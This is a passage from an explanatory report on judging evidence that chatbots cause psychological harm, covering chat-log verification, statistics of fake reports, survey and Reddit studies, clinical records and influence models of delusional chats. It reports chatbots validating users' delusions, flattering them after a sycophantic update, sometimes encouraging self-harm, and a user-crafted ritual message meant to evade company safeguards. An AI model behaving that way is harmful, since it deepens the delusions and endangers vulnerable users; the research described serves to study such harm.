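A researcher can combine several of these steps. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Some uploaded their logs through a survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation, which first removed identifying details. Journalists had already investigated the events in some logs, and interviews with many participants also matched the logs. But the researchers had no official diagnoses, and they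 note that logs often don't cover a user's whole history with chatbots.

### How a genuine log can mislead

An authentic log can still be misleading. Partial screenshots are the most common problem. A screenshot from the first night of Brooks's conversation would show ChatGPT telling him he was "not even remotely crazy", but not the eight hours that led up to it. One from the end would show ChatGPT suggesting a mental health professional and a suicide hotline. That would make the chatbot look responsible, but by then the delusion had already broken and Brooks had told it how much harm it had done. The reporter should ask for the messages before and after any screenshot, whoever supplies it.

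Custom instructions are harder to spot. A user types them into ChatGPT's settings, and they apply to every chat. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, people who open a shared link can't see them. Someone could write an instruction to "answer as an ancient oracle who tells visitors to leave their families", then ask an innocent question about a husband and share the link. The link would lead to OpenAI's site and show ChatGPT's real output, but not the instruction that shaped it. An honest user may also have set up a mystical persona months earlier and forgotten it.

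Asking to see the settings is sensible, but users can change or delete these instructions at any time, so the current ones may differ from those in use in May. OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT* explains that users can also give separate instructions to a "project", a folder of related chats, and that these override the general ones. If an article depends on ChatGPT having said something unprompted, the reporter should ask about both kinds of instructions and whether the memory feature was on, then ask ChatGPT the same question from a new account. A mild answer there doesn't disprove the log, because the original conversation may have been much longer.

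Sometimes the instruction is in the chat itself. One participant in the study by Moore and colleagues asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality despite the company's safeguards. The user refined the message while pasting it into one conversation after another, and the chatbot claimed the message had caused "emergent behavior". A reader who saw only a late conversation might think the chatbot had declared itself conscious with little prompting. Someone who read the whole series would see that the user had kept asking for that character, though the chatbot had supplied the words and then treated them as a discovery.

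Role-play is a harder case, because the same messages can come from a game or a delusion. Moore and colleagues repeatedly revised their software to tell role-play from sincere statements, but it still made mistakes. It marked 133 user messages as expressing violent thoughts, and two researchers who read them all agreed with the label for only 82. A reporter who has an AI summarise a long log should likewise read every passage the article relies on.

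A person who starts by asking for fiction may still come to believe it. One participant began by using the chatbot to write stories and ended up believing that it was a sentient version of a fictional character. Actions outside the chat are better evidence of belief. Brooks paid for a subscription when he hit the free version's limits and tried to warn security agencies. He also asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times. Someone playing a game might do one of these things, but is unlikely to do all three.

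Some services also let users rewrite the chatbot's replies. Character.AI permits this and labels such replies "edited", Michigan Public reported in 2024. A cropped screenshot or a retyped log could omit the label, so it is worth looking at the conversation in the app.

### Interviewing a distressed witness

Verification can hurt people who are telling the truth. Brooks told Michigan Public that he felt shame and embarrassment, and had suicidal thoughts after learning from ChatGPT that none of it was real. Its confident answers had misled him for three weeks, and a reporter who treats him as a suspect could easily deepen that shame. It helps to explain at the start that every source gets the same checks, and why forged evidence makes them necessary.

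A witness may still hold the belief, as James did when he opened the article about Brooks. He recognised his own experience in it, but others might react to the discovery the way Brooks did. A reporter who finds a flaw in the witness's formula should therefore think hard before announcing it at the end of a phone call to someone who is alone. It would be safer to ask early who else knows, whether the person is seeing a doctor, and whether the reporter may speak to a relative. The interview can wait if the person hasn't slept for days.

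Interviewers don't need to avoid the subject of suicide. Moore and colleagues cite clinical research suggesting that talking about suicidal thoughts can help patients, though they stress that it takes care. One of the 19 participants in their study died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. Reporters aren't therapists, so it makes sense to have a local crisis number ready and to call emergency services if someone is in immediate danger.

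Consent also needs more thought than usual. Someone in a manic episode may hand over an entire account and agree to publication, then regret both a month later. Reporters can ask again once the person has recovered, and hold the story until then if nobody else is at risk. When a relative supplies the log, the person who wrote the messages may not have consented.

A full export is better evidence than a few pages, but it may also include years of questions about health, money, a divorce or other people. The witness and the reporter can go through the list of conversations together, keep the relevant ones and note what they left out. The reporter should also get the witness's permission before sending excerpts to experts, as the Times did with Brooks, and before uploading any of the log to another chatbot. Removing the name may not hide the writer, since a current model can identify many people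 from their prose alone. Moore and colleagues removed identifying details from all their logs and still decided not to release them in full.

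## Weighing many reports together

Few witnesses will get the scrutiny that The New York Times gave Allan Brooks. Someone reading a long thread or several hundred survey forms has to weigh many reports that are mostly unchecked. Their value as evidence depends on whether the writers influenced one another and on how well the reader knows how many are fake.

### Ten witnesses and ten copies

In 1946 the American philosopher C. I. Lewis considered "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story" (quoted in Olsson 2025, *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A liar has a huge number of stories to choose from, he argued, so several liars are very unlikely to pick the same one by chance. He compared such agreement to drawing one marble at a time from a very large lot and getting the only white one every time. If the story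 is true, the witnesses can agree without such a coincidence.

The argument requires the witnesses to be independent. This means that once we know whether the event happened, learning what one witness reported doesn't change the chance that another will report it. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, derive what independent agreement is worth. Let $a$ be the probability of the claim before any reports, and let $x$ be the chance that a source reports it if it is false, divided by the chance if it is true. If $n$ equally reliable sources all report the same thing, the probability becomes

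$$P = \frac{a}{a + (1-a)\,x^{n}}$$

Suppose a harm has a 1% chance of being real, and each source is twice as likely to report it if it is real. One report raises the probability to 2%, and ten independent reports raise it to 91%. If nine of the ten reports are copies of the first, there is only one source, and the probability stays at 2%.

If $x$ is 1, no number of reports changes the probability. This would be the case on a board where people invent chatbot stories for fun as readily as they tell true ones. Lewis thought that agreement among reports counts only if each has some credibility of its own, while Laurence BonJour argued in 1985 that independent agreement is enough. *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* sets out a proof that Lewis was right under the usual definition of independence, though some philosophers reject that definition or the use of probability here.

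Lewis's argument also weakens once a story is famous. Before May 2025, someone inventing a chatbot victim could have had the chatbot do almost anything. After the Rolling Stone article, a husband convinced he had a sacred mission was the obvious choice. If one inventor in four now picks that story, two inventors will often agree without having heard of each other. The emails that reached Sam Altman in March 2025 are better evidence, person for person, than similar stories from that summer, because their writers couldn't have copied a thread that didn't exist yet. Replies within the thread are weaker evidence, because each person could read the earlier replies and had already seen the topic in the title.

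The practical remedy is to judge the reports together. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026), a paper on legal proof, compares the probability of all the testimony if the claim is true with its probability if the claim is false. When two witnesses independently tell the same unusual story, their accounts together can be stronger evidence than the sum of what each would provide alone. Judging them together also avoids counting the same evidence twice when one witness has borrowed from the other.

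Copies can still add evidence, though. In *Experts*, which is about how a novice should choose between experts who disagree, Goldman (2001) relied on the principle that an opinion that depends on another adds nothing. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that the principle isn't true in general, which matters for rumours. Someone who repeats a story may have been selective about it. If a support-group volunteer passes on 60% of the true stories she hears and 20% of the invented ones, her repetition triples the odds that a story is true, although she witnessed nothing. If she passes on everything, her repetition adds nothing. NDTV and Futurism, which both retold the Rolling Stone story, are probably closer to the volunteer who passes on everything.

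Agreement also affects how far to trust each witness. *A defense of Columbo* (2010) gives an example with witnesses who start out equally reliable. When two report that a ball was white, confidence in each is about 95%. When a third reports that it was black, confidence in each of the first two is 83%, and confidence in the third is 76%. A thread called "ChatGPT induced psychosis" rarely includes such dissenting reports. A woman whose husband used ChatGPT for a year without incident has no reason to post there, so the thread's unanimity is weak evidence.

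### When some of the reports are fake

Suppose a board would produce 10 genuine reports of a harm in a year if chatbots really cause it. If they don't, it would still produce 2, from sincere people who blame the chatbot for a coincidence. The actual number will vary by chance. If people report independently, the probability of seeing exactly $k$ reports when the average is $\lambda$ follows the Poisson distribution:

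$$P(k \mid \lambda) = \frac{\lambda^{k} e^{-\lambda}}{k!}$$

The board has a 12.5% chance of producing exactly 10 reports if the harm is real and about a 0.004% chance if it isn't, so 10 reports are about 3,300 times as likely if the harm is real. A reader who had given the harm a 10% chance of being real should now be more than 99% sure that it is.

Now add fakes, and suppose that 20 are expected whether or not the harm is real. The averages become 30 and 22. With $f$ expected fakes, the ratio is

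$$\frac{P(k \mid \text{real})}{P(k \mid \text{not real})} = \left(\frac{10+f}{2+f}\right)^{k} e^{-8}$$

Seeing 30 reports favours "real" by only about 3.7 to 1, and the same reader would end up thinking the harm is 29% likely to be real. The board still has ten genuine reports, but random variation in the number of fakes now hides them. The table shows how quickly this happens when the number of reports is exactly what we would expect if the harm is real.

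| Expected fakes | Reports seen | Odds in favour of "real" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3,300 to 1 |
| 5 | 15 | 31 to 1 |
| 10 | 20 | 9 to 1 |
| 20 | 30 | 3.7 to 1 |
| 50 | 60 | 1.8 to 1 |

This is still generous, because it assumes that the reader knows how many fakes to expect. Nobody has that number for any forum about chatbot harm, and the share of machine-written posts can't be used in its place. Suppose the reader knows only that the expected number of fakes is between 10 and 30, with every value in that range equally likely. Thirty reports then favour "real" by about 1.6 to 1, because 28 fakes and 2 coincidences would explain them nearly as well as 20 fakes and 10 victims.

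Collecting more reports doesn't fix this. Suppose the board is ten times as big, with either 100 or 20 genuine reports expected, and 300 reports arrive. If the reader knows to expect 200 fakes, the odds rise to more than 400,000 to 1. If the reader knows only that the expected number of fakes is between 100 and 300, the odds fall to about 1.2 to 1. A bigger pool reduces the effect of chance but not the reader's uncertainty about how common fakes are.

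Checking a few reports properly works much better. Suppose an investigator picks 30 of the 300 at random, tries to verify each writer, and confirms 10. About a third of the pool should be genuine if the harm is real and about a fifteenth if it isn't, so confirming 10 favours real harm by roughly 12,000 to 1. Some honest people won't reply, which makes the share of genuine reports look smaller than it is. The sample must also be random, because a reporter who follows up only the most convincing stories learns little about the rest.

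### Why the number of reports can rise without more harm

Drug-safety staff use the term "stimulated reporting" for cases where news coverage prompts more witnesses to come forward. If 1,000 people have been harmed and 0.2% of them post about it, a reader sees 2 reports. If an article raises that share to 1%, the reader sees 10. The figures are the same as in the example above, but here the number of victims hasn't changed.

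Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count of AI incidents mixes together how willing people are to report, how many people use the system, and how often use leads to harm. They tried to estimate how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when American users sought support. A language model searching the AI Incident Database found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The model's estimate was 2 harms in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025.

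Almost none of that increase comes from individual victims. Of the 2025 entries, six describe individual cases, three describe safety tests that drew harmful answers from chatbots, and three are composites. One composite is based on a warning from the American Psychological Association and another on a statement by OpenAI about its users. Nearly all the estimated harms must therefore come from the composites, so anyone quoting the totals would be comparing two deaths with a company's estimate for its whole user base.

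Mengesha and colleagues suggest comparing the growth in harm with the growth in use, partly because a bias that stays the same from year to year largely cancels out. But willingness to report probably didn't stay the same in 2025. If reports rise fivefold while use doubles, harm per use seems to have risen two and a half times. But if media coverage has also made victims two and a half times as likely to report, harm per use hasn't changed. Their framework lets analysts call a trend unclassifiable, and that may be the right label for the trend in chatbot delusions in 2025.

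One partial remedy is to look for records that predate the publicity, such as a text message, a hospital admission or the March 2025 complaint from the mother in Utah. A person's memory of when the trouble began is weaker evidence, since the article may have shaped it.

Duplicates can do even more damage than fakes. If the 10 reports in the clean pool came from two people who each posted on five boards, the evidence would favour "not real" by about 120 to 1, because two is the number expected if the harm isn't real. Software that removes identical text won't catch someone who rewrote the story for each board. Matching facts such as the month, the relationship and any unusual event works better, though two honest people may describe very similar things. Brooks has appeared in a Reddit comment, a New York Times investigation, a Michigan Public story and a former OpenAI researcher's analysis,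 so a database built from news reports could easily count him as several people.

People also choose whether to report. Someone who is deeply deluded may see nothing to complain about, and someone who recovered quickly may prefer to forget the episode. Relatives can report on behalf of the deluded person but probably don't know about the one who recovered. So even if every report is honest, the people described can be quite unlike the full group of people who were harmed.

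### What drug-safety reports can and can't do

Drug regulators have long relied on voluntary reports of side effects, knowing that some cases go unreported and some reports are wrong. These reports are good at revealing harms that nobody was looking for, especially unusual ones. Three or four good reports of a drug turning people's skin blue may be enough to start an investigation, because skin rarely turns blue by coincidence. An increase in headaches is much harder to spot because so many people already get them.

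For more common problems, analysts compare reports with other reports. Suppose 35 of 1,000 complaints about ChatGPT (3.5%) describe delusions, compared with 7 of 1,000 complaints about other chatbots (0.7%). Delusions then make up five times as large a share of the ChatGPT complaints. Analysts can make this comparison without knowing how many people use each product, and it cancels out a general reluctance to complain.

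The comparison fails when something affects the two groups differently. If newspapers keep naming ChatGPT, the wife of a man who used it is more likely to complain than the wife of a man who used Gemini. A surge in complaints about ChatGPT subscriptions would lower the ratio, because delusions would make up a smaller share of ChatGPT complaints. A high ratio is therefore a signal in the drug-safety sense, meaning a possible link that needs investigation, and it is more persuasive if it appeared before the publicity.

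Reports can't show how often chatbots harm people, because they don't show how many people were exposed. The number of people reported as harmed is unreliable too, since it leaves out everyone who didn't report and includes people who were mistaken or lying. Even an accurate count of users wouldn't help much, because someone who talks to a chatbot for 14 hours a day has a very different exposure from someone who asks it for recipes.

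A reporting scheme could still collect better testimony than Reddit does. *Technological folie à deux* (July 2025) proposed a central platform modelled on Britain's Yellow Card scheme, where users and professionals such as teachers and therapists could flag cases. An investigator can look up a therapist on a professional register, which isn't possible with a throwaway account. A form can also ask every person the same questions, including whether they have reported the case elsewhere. Au Yeung and colleagues made much the same proposal a year later. In the meantime, the nearest thing to such a scheme was a support group's web form.

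### The 185 reports

The Human Line Project, the support group that supplied some of the chat logs discussed earlier, ran the form from 7 August 2025 to 2 February 2026. In September 2026, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues published an analysis of the 237 responses, *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*. Of these, 137 came from people describing their own experience and 100 from relatives, partners or friends. The researchers removed blank entries, duplicates and those with too little detail, which left 95 first-hand and 90 second-hand reports. Almost a third of the first-hand responses were therefore unusable, compared with a tenth of the second-hand ones.

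Pairs of clinically experienced raters read each report, and a third rater settled disagreements. They found delusions in 102 of the 185 reports (55%). In 50 of those 102, the chatbot had reportedly validated the belief. The most common theme was belief that the AI was conscious. Among all 185 reports, 39 mentioned a hospital admission, 31 a lost job and 4 a death by suicide.

The raters often disagreed about whether a report described a delusion at all. Before the third rater stepped in, the first two gave the same answer for 71% of the reports and differed on about 54. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. For delusions it was 0.52, which Morrin and colleagues call only moderate. They think the short accounts often didn't describe how firmly the person held the belief.

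| What the raters looked for | First-hand reports | Second-hand reports | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusions | 48% | 62% | 0.52 |
| Loss of insight | 22% | 60% | 0.58 |
| First episode of a new mental illness | 32% | 59% | 0.35 |
| Admission to hospital | 20% | 22% | 0.74 |

Agreement was much better on hospital admission, which someone either mentioned or didn't, than on whether an illness was new, which requires a judgement about the person's past. Affected people and relatives described hospital admissions at about the same rate, but relatives were far more likely to describe lost insight. This difference may arise because people in a delusion can't see it, as the researchers suggest, or because relatives tend to write in about the worst cases.

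The paper reports a previous psychiatric diagnosis in 32% of cases, but that figure includes reports from relatives, whose form didn't ask about earlier diagnoses. Among people writing about themselves, it was 55%. So the reports don't support the idea that chatbots mostly affect people with no psychiatric history, although a chatbot could still have made things worse for someone with a previous diagnosis.

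Only 86 reports gave a month and year for when the harm began, and most of those dates fell between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues point to an update that April that made the chatbot more flattering, and to a new memory feature, but say the pattern may reflect growing use. The form's timing could also have produced the pattern, because it opened in August, soon after the first wave of news stories, when people harmed that spring and summer were the most likely to be looking for help. Someone whose husband fell ill in 2023 might never have linked his illness to a chatbot. Adele Lopez's search of Reddit is somewhat better evidence that something changed in early April, since she could rely on the dates of the posts instead of people's memories.

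The screening would not have removed a well-written fake. The paper reports no check for invented or machine-written entries and describes the reports as "unverified". The researchers also couldn't have contacted anyone, because the Human Line Project removed identifying details before handing over the data. That was a reasonable way to protect people who had written about suicide and psychosis, but it makes it impossible to tell whether some of them are among the 19 people whose chat logs Moore and colleagues studied, or among those who complained to the Federal Trade Commission.

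There is reason to expect fewer fakes here than on Reddit, because a form that only a support group reads offers no audience, votes or karma. The main finding would also hold if a fair number of the reports were fake. If a fifth were invented and all of those described a delusion, 65 genuine cases of delusion would remain. The small numbers are much more vulnerable, since four false reports could account for all of the suicides. The Human Line Project could find out more by contacting a random sample of the people who filled in the form, if it kept their names. The form for relatives did ask for a name.

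The paper describes the study as "preliminary signal detection" and says that it gives no evidence of prevalence or cause. The data came from people who chose to report harm and weren't collected for research, and the researchers couldn't confirm any diagnosis. The paper also warns that if a report doesn't mention an outcome, that isn't evidence that it didn't happen. One author is the Human Line Project's chief executive, and two others have received funding from OpenAI for unrelated research, so these interests could bias the study in either direction.

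The 102 cases can't be turned into a reliable rate, because the reports don't show what share of affected people filled in the form. The paper puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 900 million, and 102 cases among them would be about one in 9 million. The true figure would be about one in 900,000 if one affected person in ten filled in the form, and about one in 900 if only one in 10,000 did.

### Reddit posts as data on harm

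Academic researchers have mostly turned to Reddit, where they can collect thousands of posts without asking anyone. Which subreddits they choose can affect their findings as much as what people wrote.

Aghakhani and Rezapour (2026), in *Like a Therapist, But Not*, began with 4.7 million posts from 47 boards about mental health conditions. They removed deleted posts, duplicates and anything under 10 tokens, then used keywords and a language model to find 6,206 posts about using AI for therapy or emotional support. They dropped 1,080 of these because they were advertisements or irrelevant. About half of the remaining 5,126 mentioned a risk or limitation, most often addiction or dependence.

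Zhu and colleagues collected posts from two boards about harm, r/AIDangers and r/ChatbotAddiction. Difficulty with self-regulation was their largest category, at 39% of posts. This is unsurprising because r/ChatbotAddiction exists for people trying to stop using chatbots, and a different mix of posts from the two boards would have given a different figure. The paper also describes 2,428 posts, but the counts in its table of themes add up to 1,185, and the difference is not explained. The percentages are shares of the smaller number.

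Posts on the boards for mental health conditions were more favourable. Excluding neutral posts, Aghakhani and Rezapour found 1,782 that were positive about AI and 1,120 that were negative. We can't infer from either result how chatbot users in general are faring. But the contrast is a good reason to ask which boards the posts came from whenever someone cites a percentage of Reddit posts.

The two studies also screened posts differently. Aghakhani and Rezapour removed duplicates, which deals with some copying, and advertisements, which deals with companies that promote their products openly. Removing advertisements wouldn't catch a company posing as a grateful patient, because the post would look like a personal experience. Aghakhani and Rezapour describe no check for bots or machine-written text, and Zhu and colleagues describe no check on authenticity at all. Zhu and colleagues do acknowledge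 that Reddit may over-represent extreme experiences and that they can't tell whether chatbots caused the distress. Aghakhani and Rezapour are more explicit, writing that such posts shouldn't be taken as evidence of harm or benefit to individuals or populations.

A third study added the comparison group that both of these lack. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identified 3,451 Reddit users who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep", referring to the companion chatbot. The researchers compared each person's posts from the year before and the year after their first post on a Replika board. They also matched 1,984 of these users with similar users who had posted about ChatGPT and its rivals, about voice assistants, or about no AI at all. After their first post on a Replika board, the Replika users showed more signs of loneliness and suicidal thinking in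 their language than any of the three comparison groups.

This comparison is an improvement because a general rise in gloom on Reddit would affect every group. It still can't rule out that something else drove people both to Replika and to despair. A man whose wife has just died may download a companion app and start writing about loneliness in the same week, and matching him with someone whose earlier posts were similar won't account for his bereavement.

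The same researchers screened the people they interviewed more carefully than the accounts they counted. When 573 people signed up for interviews that paid $20 each, the team asked questions to test whether they really used companion chatbots, excluded those with inconsistent answers, and eventually interviewed 18. They describe no equivalent check on the Reddit accounts, where two words were enough to qualify as a Replika user. Fake accounts could distort the results, because if someone bought an old account and began using it to post about Replika, its language would change abruptly at the point where the study starts looking for an effect.

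## Checking reports against usage logs and health records

An invented Reddit post leaves no trace in a hospital's records or a chatbot company's logs. Those records, along with chat logs that users give to researchers, can therefore help check forum testimony. These sources also contain errors, and each covers only some of the people whom chatbots may have harmed.

### OpenAI's weekly estimates

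The psychosis estimate described earlier was one of three that OpenAI published in October 2025. The table converts the percentages into numbers of people, again using 800 million weekly users.

| Sign in the user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (includes implicit signs) |
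| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some users belong to more than one group, so adding the rows would count them twice.

OpenAI wrote detailed guides describing each kind of troubling conversation, and outside clinicians reviewed the guides. Its system then flagged conversations in real use. OpenAI accepted some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases, but it gave no figures for false alarms or missed cases.

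Au Yeung and colleagues point out that nobody outside the company has validated the estimates. Independent clinicians could estimate how many flags are false alarms by reading a few hundred flagged conversations with the names removed. Finding the cases that the system misses would take much more reading, because a random 1,000 users would include fewer than one true case on average if the 0.07% is right. Clinicians would also disagree. Those who graded ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed on 71% to 77% of them, and they were judging the chatbot's behaviour, not the user's state of mind.

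The 560,000 is also a count for one week. The yearly total could be anywhere from 560,000, if the same people show these signs every week, to about 29 million, if they are different people each week. OpenAI didn't say how many users show the signs in more than one week.

Illness unrelated to ChatGPT could explain OpenAI's entire count. If, for illustration, 3 in 1,000 users had a psychotic illness that chatbot use did not cause, ChatGPT would have 2.4 million such users, more than four times the number OpenAI counted. The count may also include novelists and people who were pretending, because logs show what people typed but not whether they meant it.

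OpenAI's test results are better evidence that the complaints had some basis. The company collected more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations and graded the chatbot's replies automatically. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 met the company's own standards 27% of the time, and the October version 92%. OpenAI picked these conversations because they were likely to draw bad replies, so the 27% figure is a poor guide to ordinary use. But to announce the improvement, OpenAI had to concede that its default model had often mishandled the kind of conversation people were complaining about.

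OpenAI's October 2025 figures were still the standard reference in August 2026, when Au Yeung and colleagues cited them. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also cited them in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, where they contrasted OpenAI's figure of 0.01% of messages with a report that 72% of teenagers had used chatbots as "companions". They suggest that such figures may differ so much because they measure different things. A second release from OpenAI might not show a trend, since the company warned that later measurements may not be comparable as its definitions change.

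OpenAI could learn more by running one unchanged detector over old conversations. If signs of delusion rose during the few days in April 2025 when the overly flattering update was in use, then fell afterwards, that would be stronger evidence of causation than a single week's count. A few days may be too short for a delusion to form, but it is long enough to see whether ChatGPT endorsed more delusions.

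### What psychiatrists wrote down

Østergaard's group searched the psychiatric records of the Central Denmark Region, which has about 1.4 million inhabitants. The search covered 53,974 patients and 10.7 million notes from September 2022 to 12 June 2025. The group looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 variants, such as "ChatGBT", that ChatGPT had suggested.

They found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read each note separately and settled disagreements by discussion. They judged that the notes on 38 patients were compatible with harm from a chatbot, meaning that chatbot use might have contributed to the patient's symptoms. Delusions were the main problem for 11 of the 38, suicidal thoughts or self-harm for six, and eating disorders for five. The notes also described 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example as company when they were lonely.

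The 38 patients are 0.07% of those in the search, which is coincidentally the same percentage that OpenAI reported for psychosis and mania. The Danish figure is the share of psychiatric patients with any apparent chatbot harm in their notes over nearly three years, while OpenAI's is the share of all users who showed signs of those conditions in one week.

The Danish count is probably too low. Staff didn't routinely ask about chatbots, and a note that mentioned only Gemini or Replika would not have matched the search. According to Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard believes the study shows only "the tip of the iceberg". The university also reports a clear increase in such notes over time, which he attributes partly to greater awareness among staff.

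The dates make copying unlikely. The Rolling Stone article appeared in early May 2025, so all but the last few weeks of notes were written before the story was widely known. Østergaard works in the same hospital system, so some staff may have heard of his 2023 warning, but few of their patients would have.

However, a psychiatrist's notes about ChatGPT are still the patient's testimony unless the psychiatrist has seen the conversation. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, notes that some patients mention using a chatbot but not what they told it. The Danish researchers also couldn't publish details of the 38 cases because someone might have recognised the patients, so readers can't judge how strong each case is.

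Published case reports give those details for one patient at a time, and they can show whether the illness or the chatbot use came first. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old man who thought that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. Doctors diagnosed a first episode of psychosis and prescribed an antipsychotic. Six weeks later he had improved little, and instead of a few hours of gaming and social media, he now spent most evenings alone with a chatbot. Because his psychosis came before the heavy chatbot use, the chatbot is unlikely to have started the illness, though it may have interfered with treatment.

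*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes another mixed case. The clinicians considered the chatbot one of several factors in the patient's deterioration, not the main cause.

Case reports can't show how common these harms are, because doctors write up the patients they find unusual. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (October 2026), Bergson, Vassall and colleagues reviewed records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee to estimate how common AI psychosis was among its patients. They cited only one earlier analysis of how often it occurs, the Danish one. Any review of old notes will miss patients whose doctors never asked about chatbots.

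Au Yeung and colleagues recommend that psychiatrists routinely take a "technological history". If clinics did this, researchers could compare patients who have new psychosis with similar people who don't. Suppose 30 in 100 of the patients had been talking to a chatbot for hours a day, compared with 10 in 100 of the others. That would be a strong signal, but early psychosis could be leading people to use chatbots, as it may have done with the 19-year-old. The researchers would have to establish when the heavy use began, ideally from the dates in the chat logs. No such surveillance existed when Morrin and colleagues analysed their 185 unverified reports.

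### What 19 people's logs show

Chat logs show what the chatbot wrote, which medical records rarely do. The 19 logs that Moore and colleagues collected contain 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of those cases, and it encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. The sample is small and the users are unusual, but the logs leave little doubt that chatbots sometimes give such harmful replies.

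Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used logs of 390,447 messages from 19 people's chats to examine who was influencing whom. The chatbot may merely echo a delusion the user brings, or the two may reinforce each other.

A language model read each message, along with the three before it, and labelled whether the writer endorsed a delusion. It flagged 15% of users' messages and 29% of chatbots' messages. When the researchers compared its labels with the majority view of three human raters, the raters agreed with 67% of its flags on users' messages and 75% of those on chatbots' messages. The model caught about 80% of the messages that the raters considered delusional. If those error rates hold throughout the logs, about 13% of users' messages and 26% of chatbots' messages endorsed a delusion, so chatbots did so about twice as often as users.

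The researchers then estimated how much each delusional message raises the chance of another. For the user's next message, in simplified form, the model is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta_{U} z_{U} + \beta_{C} z_{C}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the message endorses a delusion, and $\alpha$ sets the user's starting level. The terms $z_U$ and $z_C$ are running totals of the user's and the chatbot's earlier delusional messages. Each total rises with a new delusional message and fades by a fixed proportion at every turn. The $\beta$ values set how strongly each total affects $p$. A matching equation covers the chatbot's messages.

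When the researchers left the chatbot's influence on the user out of the model, it fitted the logs significantly worse. The table gives the estimates for all four kinds of influence, and its fourth column is calculated from the half-lives.

| Influence | Initial strength (β) | Half-life in turns | Left after two turns | Average over the logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 5% | 0.24 |
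| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 18% | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 56% | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 58% | 1.09 |

A user's delusional message strongly affects the chatbot's reply, but the effect is almost gone two turns later. The chatbot's own messages affect its later ones for longer, and the effect adds up. An average effect of 1.09 on the log-odds scale roughly triples the odds. For a typical chatbot in the sample, that would raise the chance of endorsing a delusion in any given message from about 7% to about 19%. Mehta and colleagues conclude that users tend to set off a delusion and chatbots then keep it going.

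This evidence shows prediction but may not show cause. Suppose a man is becoming manic and sleeping less each night. His messages grow more deluded and the chatbot mirrors them. The chatbot's messages then help predict his next ones, even if they have no effect on him. The statistical model adjusts for his earlier messages, but it relies on labels that are often wrong. If the software misses a delusion in his message but detects it in the chatbot's reply, the model would attribute his later delusions to the chatbot.

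The labeling could also create some of the pattern. Because the software saw the three preceding messages, it may have been more likely to flag a reply like "yes, exactly" when the chatbot had just written something delusional. Those labels may be correct, but they are not independent of the ones before them. Human raters could label the messages without seeing the earlier ones to test how much this matters, though they would misread many short replies. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that some labels are wrong and that they did not run an experiment, which they say would be unethical.

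The main evidence that the logs are genuine is still the corroboration by journalists and interviewers described earlier. Neither Moore and colleagues nor Mehta and colleagues mention checking for edited files when they describe how they gathered the logs. But in many cases a forger would also have had to deceive an interviewer or a reporter, and nobody has suggested that any donor did.

Selection is a bigger problem than forgery in these logs. Many donors came through the Human Line Project, and Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. They also thank Allan Brooks for helping them find participants. The logs are much better evidence than the project's survey forms, but they come from the same circle of people.

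Researchers can use genuine logs for experiments that put no one at risk. *DelusionEval* (2026) takes 589 conversation excerpts from 18 users who reported delusional spirals and has newer models write the next reply. The newer models still behaved in ways associated with those spirals. Since each model continues the same conversations, differences between their replies come from the models themselves or from randomness in generating text. The test can't show how a better reply would have affected the user.

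### When the complaining users were right

Companies also receive complaints that their chatbots have become worse at ordinary work. Simon Willison observed in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (2025) that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. When users made this complaint about Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, Anthropic replied that it had found no widespread problem and had not changed the model, according to The Decoder's *Users claim Claude AI is getting dumber, Anthropic says it's not*.

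Users who complained in August 2025 were right, and Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces their complaints to three faults in the systems that run its models. Users who complained about Claude Code between March and April 2026 were also right, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces those complaints to three other causes.

| What went wrong | Period | What users might notice |
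|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer conversations | 5 August – 4 September 2025 | Worse answers, repeatedly, for some users only |
| Misconfigured servers chose very unlikely words | 25 August – 2 September 2025 | Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, errors in code |
| A software fault sometimes dropped the likeliest next word | From 25–26 August, with fixes on 4–12 September 2025 | Odd results that came and went |
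| Claude Code spent less effort on each task by default | 4 March – 7 April 2026 | Less intelligent answers |
| Claude Code kept discarding its earlier reasoning | 26 March – 10 April 2026 | Forgetfulness and repetition |
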